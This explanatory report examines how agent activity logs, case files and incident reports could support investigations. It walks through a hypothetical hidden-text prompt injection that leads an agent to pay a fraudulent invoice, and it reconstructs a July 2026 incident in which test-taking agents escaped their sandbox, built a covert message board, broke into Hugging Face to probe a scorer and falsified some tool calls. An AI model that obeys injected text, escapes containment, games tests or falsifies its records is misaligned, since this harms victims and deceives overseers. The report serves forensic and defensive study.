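# Standardized activity records for AI agents as a basis for incident reporting

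## What are activity records, and what does an incident investigation need from them?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, running a program or sending money. Each action can leave an activity record, a machine-written entry that gives the time, actor, action and result. When an agent causes harm, investigators use these records to find out what happened. They often have to collect them from several companies, because the model's developer, the company using the agent and the companies whose services the agent accesses each keep their own. A common format could make the records easier to combine and give regulators reports that they can check against evidence and compare with one another.

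In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) described activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs that an agent exchanges with its users or tools. They expected these logs to help investigators link an agent's behaviour to particular choices by its users.

### A false invoice

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to handle its supplier mail. The furniture maker is the deployer, the company that uses the agent. Another company, the developer, built the model and runs it on its own servers. The harness is the software between the two, which passes the model its instructions and carries out its requests. One morning an email arrives that seems to come from a timber supplier, with an invoice for $48,000. It also contains a line addressed to any AI assistant, in white text on a white background, which no human reader would notice. The line says that the supplier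 has changed banks, gives a new account number and says that the purchasing manager has already approved the payment.

The harness sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), the day's task and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run an outside function. This one is to fetch new mail. The harness fetches the email and sends the model its full text, including the white letters. The model then writes a reasoning trace, the text in which it works out what to do, and makes a second tool call to pay $48,000 to the new account. The harness passes the order to the bank, which returns a payment reference, and the model reports to the accounts department that it has paid the invoice. Six weeks later, the timber supplier says it never sent that invoice.

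The company and the sum are invented, but criminals do use this technique, called prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. In October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security described an invoice fraud campaign that used prompt injection against email agents. Fraudsters also succeed without prompt injection. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, described a campaign of more than a million emails in which attackers posed as executives and told accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000.

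Four organisations may hold records of the furniture maker's payment:

- The model provider can keep every request that the harness sent, with the text of the email in it, and every response, with the model version and the time. It can also keep the complete reasoning trace.
- The furniture maker has the harness's log of tool calls and results, the agent's settings, and whatever its accounting system holds on orders and approvals.
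- The email host has the original message, with the white text and the routing data, and perhaps a log of when the agent's account opened it.
- The bank has the payment order: the amount, the receiving account, the time and the credentials that authorised it.

Much of this is telemetry, data that software sends automatically while it runs so engineers can monitor it. Each organisation writes its records to its own schema, an agreed set of field names, types and meanings. The bank's field for the payer and the harness's field for the user may well hold different values for the same clerk.

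Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied what OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, leaves on the deployer's machine. They installed it on a virtual machine, put it through a series of actions and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. Every tool call left a pair of entries. One gives the tool's name, its arguments and a unique identifier, and the other repeats the identifier and adds the output, the time and an error flag. An investigator of the false invoice could use such a pair to find the account number that the agent sent and the reference that the bank returned.

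Other traces were less complete. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. It does not store the full context, meaning all the text the model was given when it chose an action. It can record only what the model provider returns of the reasoning trace, which is a summary for current Claude and Gemini models.

A log can also record an action but omit details that an investigation needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish between actions that a log covers and actions that an auditor can recover from it. The entry "payment tool called, success" covers the furniture maker's payment, but an auditor could not reconstruct the payment from it without the amount and account number. The paper also proves that if a schema has no field for information a rule depends on, investigators cannot tell from the log alone whether the agent broke the rule, however many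 events the log contains. For example, if a rule requires a manager's prior approval for any payment to a new account, a log with no field for approvals cannot show whether the agent complied.

### The record, the case file and the report

The term "incident records" is often used for three different things: the activity record, the case file and the incident report. The activity record is raw evidence that software writes as events happen, usually before anyone knows that something has gone wrong. An investigator assembles the case file afterwards from many activity records and other material. The case file for the false invoice would hold copies of the records from all four organisations, notes on who made the copies and when, a timeline, an interview with the purchasing manager, a judgement about the cause, and perhaps the results of running the model on the same email again. The incident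 report is a much shorter notice to an authority, an affected party or a shared body.

Forensic researchers make the same distinctions. Gruber and Hilgert separate reconstructing an agent's actions, which yields a factual record of what it did and when, from attribution, which they call interpretive because it reasons about traces already found and recovers no new ones. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. They point out that engineers treat logs and traces as operational data, whereas evidence needs documented custody and must withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the evidence a company must log for reconstruction from the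 information it discloses. They do so partly because an attacker might target a company that has a duty to report, simply to expose its secrets through the report.

A standard for one of the three does not cover the other two. A schema for activity records can specify how a harness records a payment, but not which other records an investigator should gather or how to preserve and weigh them. The entry for the $48,000 payment would look the same if a clerk had honestly asked for it. The schema also cannot settle when the furniture maker must report, or to whom. Those duties come from law and often depend on the harm done, which no log entry contains when it is written. People learn only weeks later, for example, whether the bank got the money back.

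Report templates do not create evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three templates. The European Commission's draft covers product identifiers and software versions and includes open questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" The furniture maker could answer that question with "the agent paid a fraudulent invoice" without having kept any logs. The proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls for more technical documentation. The OECD's proposal puts more weight on how the system was being used, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences to a lack of agreement on what reports are for. A report meant to support causal analysis needs far more than one that only flags a case for further inquiry.

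### Causes and the information that bears on them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident to work out what an investigator should ask for. They borrow from the "human factors" methods of safety-critical industries such as aviation, which trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices down to one person's slip. Their chain for agents has three kinds of cause.

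System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and include how someone defined the task, the tools the agent had, and the information it met. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. They are the factors closest to the harm, and they arise because of the system and the context. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" as an analytic category and do not assume that agents think as people do.

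All three kinds apply to the false invoice. The harness had no filter for hidden text, and the model's training had not taught it to ignore commands in incoming mail; these are system factors. The context included the line of white text and a payment tool that accepted new accounts without a second signature. The cognitive error was treating a sentence in a supplier's email as an order from the employer. Sorting causes this way is useful because different people can act on each. The model provider can retrain the model, and the furniture maker can limit the payment tool that same afternoon. Ezell and colleagues concede that the boundaries are not always sharp, and they advise analysts to file a factor under whichever category best points to a remedy.

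An investigator needs three kinds of information to test such explanations. The first is activity logs, which contain the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including filters. The second is system documentation and access, which includes design documents, training details, change logs and sometimes the ability to rerun the same model version. The third is information about tools, including what each tool was, what it allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it and what state the tool was in.

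Ezell and colleagues divide this material by who should see it. An incident report would name the exact model and system version, link to public documentation, describe the tools, and include redacted or harmless parts of the activity logs and runtime settings that help others reproduce the event. Developers and deployers would keep the rest private and release it to investigators on request: complete logs with times and anonymised user and session identifiers, change logs, internal documentation, and each exchange with a tool. For serious incidents, they would also arrange secure access to the model. The furniture maker's report would quote the white line and describe the payment tool, while the rest of its mailbox would stay private until an investigator asked for it.

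Investigators depend on companies keeping complete logs, which costs money and puts personal data at risk. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The furniture maker learned of the fraud after six weeks, by which time a provider following a 30-day rule would have deleted its copy of the reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage wherever agents help with financial decisions or can buy things, which would cover this case.

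The records of the false invoice differ a good deal in what they can reveal about each kind of cause:

| Record and holder | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, responses and reasoning trace (model provider) | The wording of the system prompt, but not the effects of training | The white line as it reached the model | The best available evidence of how the model took the line |
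| Training documentation and change logs (model provider) | Whether a recent update weakened the model's resistance to injected commands | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| Harness log and settings (furniture maker) | Whether a filter ran, and with what result | The tools on offer and the payment details | What the agent did; why, only as far as the provider's summary goes |
| Original email and access log (email host) | Nothing | The white line, the route of the message and the time of opening | Nothing |
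| Payment order (bank) | Nothing | The receiving account and the credentials used | Only the final act |

The bank and the email host have the most reliable records, but those records explain the least about why the payment happened. The reasoning trace is the most informative record, but only one company holds it, and it may not accurately reflect the process that produced the payment.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. Using only public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the failure to filter it as a system factor, but they could not determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them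 as malicious and complied anyway. These errors call for different fixes, and investigators would need the activity logs and the reasoning trace to tell which one occurred.

Pustozerova and colleagues find the framework incomplete when there is an attacker. They would also record what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, who delegated each task to whom, which parts of the system trust which others, and how agents communicate with each other. Of these, the memory record matters most for the false invoice. Suppose the white line had not requested a payment and had only led the agent to save the supplier's "new" bank details. When a genuine invoice arrived in the summer, the agent would pay the thief. That day's log would show a genuine email and a routine payment, and investigators could trace the cause only through a record of the earlier write to memory.

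Even with good records, what each party can conclude depends on what it can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a similar incident, in which an assistant at a financial advisory firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product and triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and tool calls but cannot look inside the model. The model provider can test whether poisoned training data contributed. Unless the others cooperate, an outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and is much less confident in its conclusion.

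### Four tests for activity records

Whether activity records can support incident reporting comes down to four questions.

An incident investigation can use activity records only if someone turned on logging beforehand, recorded the right fields, and kept the records until the harm was discovered. If a zero-retention agreement applies or logs are kept for only 24 hours, there may be no records left by the time the investigation begins.

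The harness's log and the bank's ledger both record the $48,000 payment, but investigators can match the two entries with certainty only if they share a value, such as the payment reference. Engineers call a value passed between systems for this purpose a correlation identifier. Without one, investigators can match entries by amount and time when there is one payment to find, but this is less reliable when an agent makes hundreds a day.

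Investigators need records they can trust. The furniture maker controls its own harness log and may have reasons to make its approval procedure look better than it was. Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation of any audit, because every other finding depends on a record that nobody has secretly changed.

Activity records need to reach someone who can act on them. The bank might still recall the money if it heard within hours. The email host could block the sender for its other customers, and the model provider could train against the white line. Each would need a different part of the evidence, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard procedure for outside investigators to obtain the part a model provider holds. Ezell and colleagues add that no secure system exists for passing sensitive incident data between organisations, and that the regulators most likely to receive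 it may lack the expertise to analyse it.

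## How was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 reconstructed?

In July 2026, AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test, and no person had directed them to attack anyone. Each company held part of the evidence, but neither knew that the other's records concerned the same event until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The case therefore gives some indication of how much a common record format would have helped.

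### The sequence of events

OpenAI had warnings two months before the incident. According to its technical report of August 2026, an agent in a training run on 12 May could not reach a file that its task required, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for the file. Artifactory is a store of software packages that OpenAI ran so that agents could install programs without open internet access. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own, which turned the store into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed some forbidden internet access.

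On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic put Artifactory out of service, and the next day responders found signs of an intruder with administrator control. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

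OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, adds that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

From 8 July, events ran in parallel at the two companies:

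| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July | Agents in the resumed test rebuild the message board and reach the internet | The agents have not yet reached its production systems |
| 11–13 July | The test keeps running | Agents break into production systems; staff detect them and cut off their access |
| 16 July | No known connection | Discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
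| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | Still does not know whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual credential activity, and an investigation begins | No known connection |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models carried out the intrusion | Its chief executive comments in OpenAI's announcement |

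The sources differ by one day on the date of the customer inquiry. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives 16 July, while OpenAI's later technical report gives 17 July.

### What Hugging Face worked from

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion in its own telemetry. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. By 16 July its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events. They could work out which credentials the attacker had touched and which actions were decoys, but they did not know who the attacker was. The disclosure describes an autonomous agent system that seemed to run on a harness made for security research. It does not establish whether the model was a commercial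 one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

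The record begins two days before the break-in because its main source lay outside Hugging Face's network. The agents had taken over a code-testing sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on the public internet, and they used it as a base for the whole campaign. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. Its analysts used these logs to recover the commands the agents had run and the answers they had submitted to the test. They then matched the commands with Hugging Face's own platform logs, including those of the machines that process datasets. In the case of the false invoice, the equivalent would be the bank obtaining the furniture maker's harness log and comparing it with its own ledger.

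The reconstruction has gaps. Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs, so 17,600 is a minimum. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent and split it into pieces, and the analysts deciphered most but not all of it. Hugging Face could only infer the motive. It also could not tell how many agents had attacked it. The summary refers throughout to "the agent", but OpenAI's records later showed that hundreds had taken part.

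Some evidence came from outside both companies' logs. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the AI security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories.

The volume of evidence was a problem too. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, so investigators had to find the few thousand that mattered. Hugging Face gave this job to its own AI agents. It first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

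A common record format would not have solved the problem with the filters, because they reacted to the commands themselves, and any format useful to an investigator has to preserve the commands.

### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. OpenAI had detailed records of its own agents' actions, and Hugging Face had a log of what had happened to its servers, but neither company had a reason to compare them.

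The alert of 19 July concerned unusual use of accounts tied to Artifactory and did not suggest a connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on an outside service, which the technical report calls Organization 1. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after suffering a break-in, and that while investigating it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

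Matching credentials, a hostname and an account name linked the two inquiries, though no one had created any of these as a correlation identifier. The credentials alone did not prove that the cases were the same, since two intruders can steal the same password, and agents had found many of the Hugging Face credentials they used exposed on the internet. OpenAI's report says only that the credential match made a common incident possible, and that the hostname and account name further supported it.

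OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its 21 July announcement that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the intrusion when the two teams connected. They connected about ten days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

### The outside review

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, investigators could use the agents' reasoning traces, which Hugging Face had never had. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the traces. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and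 files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The reviewers had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had no ready list of the agents involved, so it had to search for them. It first supplied about 285 transcripts with signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. After the reviewers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of the message board, and found 1,196.

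To see how much was still missing, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were missing fragments, partly because resetting an agent's environment wiped its recent history. Allowing for those gaps, the reviewers had records of a little over 90% of the activity.

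The transcripts also lacked a basic field, the time of each action, and gave only approximate start and end times for each agent. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The reviewers devised a way to estimate them and checked it against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

The agents' names also confused the reviewers. Agents chose their own names on the message board, and the agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841. A later agent with the same task took the name PHASEONE with a different ending and coordinated much of the work. The reviewers at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

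Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, but the reviewers concluded from the reasoning traces that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answer but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Better protection of the solutions would therefore not have removed these agents' motive.

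The review leaves out much of the evidence needed to judge how the incident might have gone differently. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the first message boards in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Information about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself, though it engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its investigation.

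The reviewers had more text than three people could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. Safety filters obstructed their work at first, as they had obstructed Hugging Face's, until OpenAI gave them a version of the model without them. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of them.

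### What a common format would have changed

The longest delay, from late May to early July, had little to do with record formats. On 27 June responders knew which test the agents were taking and that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. They knew enough to consider stopping the test, but the on-call staff advised against it. Eight days later the leaders of the next response did not know about the message board. A more uniform log would have helped them only if someone had searched it for earlier signs of the same behaviour. They lacked a short internal report on the June finding, filed where they would see it. Such a report would have covered a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and someone would have had to decide that it was worth writing.

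From 8 to 19 July, the main problem was monitoring. The agents discussed their plans in reasoning traces that OpenAI was storing, but no alert led OpenAI to stop them. The test ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, and according to the technical report, its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. A standard schema might have made it easier to run existing detection software on the transcripts, because such software depends on known field names. OpenAI would still have had to install the software and assign someone to respond to its alerts. The search that later found 1,196 transcripts was simple, but it required knowing the board's address.

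Hugging Face also had a delay, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that alerts moved too slowly that weekend, a problem of staffing and alert rules.

The companies could most plausibly have saved time between 17 and 20 July. If Hugging Face had found the Artifactory hostname by the 17th and shown it to OpenAI, someone at OpenAI would probably have recognised the company's own server, which could have brought the discovery forward by three days. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, which had cut the agents off on 13 July. But the agents were still attacking OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI might have stopped the test before they gained administrator access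 to a research cluster on 19 July. Others could also have been warned earlier, because agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

To make that link, the companies needed to exchange only a few lines of text, such as hostnames, which look much the same in any schema. Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was, so it had reason to be careful about releasing such details, and its disclosure named no accounts or hostnames. A trusted channel for comparing these details would have been more useful than a common format.

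If OpenAI had given every agent a registered number and its harness had attached that number to all outgoing requests, Hugging Face probably still could not have used it to look up the owner on the first day. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's controls on outgoing traffic and were working from a third party's machine with other people's credentials, so the number would probably have been lost, and the agents had no reason to add it themselves. A number stored in every sandbox might have leaked to Hugging Face, as the Artifactory hostname did, but investigators could not have counted on that. Identifiers of this kind are better suited to agents doing approved work, like the furniture maker's payment agent, than to agents that have escaped.

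Inside OpenAI, a common format and identifiers would have been more useful. If each entry had included a time, an agent identifier and a model version, the reviewers would not have had to estimate when actions happened or work out which names belonged to agents. OpenAI could have selected the relevant transcripts more directly, though it would still have needed the message board's records to know who had used it. The model version might have helped with containment too. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack had stopped, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. With a searchable record of which model each agent was running, they could have found it sooner.

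Hugging Face was lucky to recover the logs from the Modal customer's sandbox. That customer was another victim of the agents and had no evident reason to keep records of what they did there. If the agents had erased the logs, Hugging Face would have had to rely on its platform logs and the files left in public. OpenAI's transcripts recorded the commands the agents sent, and could have filled much of the gap if they had been in a common format. But Hugging Face could not have asked for them until it knew whose agents had attacked it.

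## What do the existing schemas record about an agent's actions?

The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had to estimate when each action happened and work out which names belonged to which agent. Published schemas, which fall into two families, already have fields for both. Engineers use the first family to find out why a program is slow, expensive or failing, so its records show how the steps of a task fit together and how long each took. Security teams use the second to look for intruders across many products, so its records show who did what to which system. Investigators of agent incidents can use both, although neither was designed for them. Other efforts, such as the signed record formats in draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the ISO/IEC 24970 project on AI system logging, are more directly intended for evidence and compliance.

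### OpenTelemetry's agent spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry. Its basic record is the span, which describes one timed step of a task. The linked spans of a task form a trace. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the trace and usually that of its parent, the step that started it, so software can put the steps back in order. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard field names for model calls and agents' actions. If the furniture maker's harness followed them, the false invoice would leave a trace like this:

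```
invoke_agent invoice-assistant
├── chat example-model
├── execute_tool fetch_mail
├── chat example-model
├── execute_tool send_payment
└── chat example-model
```

The top span covers the whole task. It contains three model calls and two tool calls, one to fetch the mail and one to pay.

The conventions give each field one of four requirement levels. Software must always fill in a "required" field, and must fill in a "conditionally required" field when a stated condition holds, such as the value being available. It should normally include a "recommended" field but may leave it out. An "opt-in" field stays empty unless the user switches it on.

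OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a create-agent span for when someone sets up an agent, usually on a remote service. Software must record the operation's name and the model provider. It must also record the agent's identifier, name, description and version, and the model requested, if they are available. Recording the system prompt is opt-in. An agent that runs inside the deployer's own software may never produce this span.

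The invoke-agent span covers one run of the agent. It repeats the identifying fields and adds a conversation identifier, settings such as the temperature (how random the output is), the reason the model stopped, and the number of input and output tokens (pieces of text). The chat history, the model's output, the system prompt and the tool definitions are opt-in.

OpenTelemetry later split this span in two, one for agents on remote services and one for agents running in the same program as their caller. The earlier span required software to record the model the caller requested, if available, and recommended also recording the model that responded. These can differ because a caller may request "gpt-4" and the provider may answer with a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". The newer span for remote agents includes only the requested model. To learn which version responded, an investigator would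 need the spans for the individual model calls, and the remote service may be the only party that has them.

Even the recorded provider name can be wrong, because many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format but run other companies' models. OpenTelemetry therefore defines this field as the software's best identification of the provider, which may differ from the actual one.

The execute-tool span, in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, is the closest thing to a record of an action. It has these fields:

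| Field | Meaning | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Always "execute_tool" for this span | Required |
| `error.type` | The kind of error | Required if the call failed |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool, such as "send_payment" | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | An identifier for this one call | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.description`, `gen_ai.tool.type` | What the tool does and where it runs | Recommended if available |
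| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | What the agent sent to the tool | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool returned, if the call succeeded | Opt-in |

The span has no field for the agent or the model because its parent spans already record them. That works well for an engineer who can see the whole trace, but a bank that received only the payment span could not tell from these fields which agent had sent the order.

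A missing span is also weak evidence that nothing happened. Automatic monitoring may miss calls to tools that run inside a company's own code, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for those calls by hand.

### Why prompts and tool contents are usually missing

By default, software that follows the conventions should not record instructions, user messages or model outputs. OpenTelemetry explains that this text is often sensitive and very long, storage costs money, regulations may apply, and companies may want to limit access to user data more strictly than access to operational data. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also opt-in.

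A company that wants to record the contents can write them directly on the spans, or keep them in separate storage and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option best suited to testing environments. It recommends separate storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the company can then set different access rules for the contents. But the specification doesn't yet define a common way to write the reference (that part is still marked "TODO"), so two companies could both follow the advice and leave investigators with different kinds of reference.

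With the default settings, the furniture maker's trace would show that the agent called the payment tool at 09:14 and that the call took about a second and ended without an error. It would not contain the amount, the account number or the hidden line of white text in the email. With content recording on, the tool's arguments would include the account number, and the model's input would include the email with its hidden text. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* show such input as a list of messages, each with its text and a role, such as "system" or "user".

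Even with content recording turned on, some contents may be lost. Software may let users filter or shorten messages, and the code that sends contents to separate storage can alter them before they are added to the span. Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to find a slow payment tool, but it will probably miss one fraudulent payment among thousands. OpenTelemetry recommends running the upload code whether or not the system keeps the span, so a company could still have the text after losing the trace.

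### Still in development

OpenTelemetry labels its generative AI conventions "Development", which means names and rules may still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, found changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. It also reorganised the chat history, because recording each message as a separate event had made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools.

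In 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions out of its main collection so that they could develop at their own pace. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, dates the new repository to 5 May. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June and reports that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. The main project's list of fields, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, now marks every current field as moved.

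Old and new names will coexist for some time. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old names by default and to offer the new ones as an option. This protects companies whose dashboards depend on the old names. An investigator may therefore find two sets of records that both follow OpenTelemetry, one with the provider under `gen_ai.system` and the other with it under `gen_ai.provider.name`.

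Some of the later additions would help investigators. According to Wang, the new repository has conventions for planning steps and memory operations. A record of memory operations could expose fraud committed by changing the bank details an agent has saved.

### OCSF and its AI profile

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open schema for storing security events from different products in a common format. A guide from Tenzir, a security data software company, describes the schema's parts. An attribute is a named field with a fixed data type, such as a time or an IP address. An object groups attributes that describe one thing, such as a user or a device. An event class lists the attributes and objects for one kind of event, and a category groups related classes.

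An agent's tool call fits best in OCSF's API Activity class (6003), which covers requests from one program to another to create, read, update or delete something. The class belongs to category 6, Application Activity. OCSF also numbers the activities within each class and combines the two numbers into an event type. "Create" is activity 1, so its event type in this class is 6003 × 100 + 1 = 600301. Security software can therefore find every event of that type without knowing which product produced it. Tenzir lists the category, the class and a severity rating among the fields required for every such event.

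OCSF uses profiles to cover AI instead of adding a new class. Splunk's *Elevating Security* explains that a profile is a set of extra attributes that can be added to several classes. A database query by an agent is still a database query, and creating an AI version of each existing class would quickly increase the number of classes.

OCSF version 1.8.0, which AWS dates to 16 March 2026, added a profile called `ai_operation`. Its `ai_model` object describes the model, and its `message_context` object describes the exchange around it. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a browsable copy generated from the development version 1.9.0, lists three classes that the profile applies to: API Activity, Datastore Activity and Process Activity, which covers programs that start or stop. Within the profile, `ai_model` is recommended and `message_context` is optional. An `ai_model` object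 must name the provider and the model, and the model's identifier and version are recommended.

The `message_context` object mainly records the circumstances of a message, including the protocol, the client, the session and each party's role. AWS adds that the profile includes token counts. VentureBeat gave the example of a customer support bot that starts giving customers internal troubleshooting advice. The security team could use these fields to see which model and provider handled the exchange, which role each message had, and how the token counts changed. A sudden rise in the counts would be a useful warning, but the team would need the text of the messages to learn which internal advice had leaked.

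OCSF records who was responsible better than OpenTelemetry's AI conventions do. According to lmodel, OCSF's `actor` object can identify the user, application or process behind an action and the service that invoked it, and can include a list of authorisations. Query's *API Activity*, documentation for a data model derived from OCSF, explains that an authorisation entry gives the outcome of a permission check and any policies behind it. For the false invoice, such an entry could show that the agent's account had permission to make payments, but not that anyone had approved this payment.

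### OWASP's mapping and Microsoft's schema

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes an Agent Observability Standard that specifies how to convert agents' steps into OCSF events. In OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, a tool call becomes an API Activity event that lists the agent as the user, with the type "AI Agent", and the tool's server as the service. Existing security software can then process the agent's actions alongside everyone else's.

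OWASP puts the details specific to agents (the tool's arguments, the model and the reasoning) in a part of the event called `unmapped`, which OCSF reserves for data that has no standard field. Its examples declare schema version 1.0.0, so they do not use the `ai_model` object that OCSF added in 2026. Security software that reads only the standard fields would show that an agent had contacted a database server, but not what the agent had requested.

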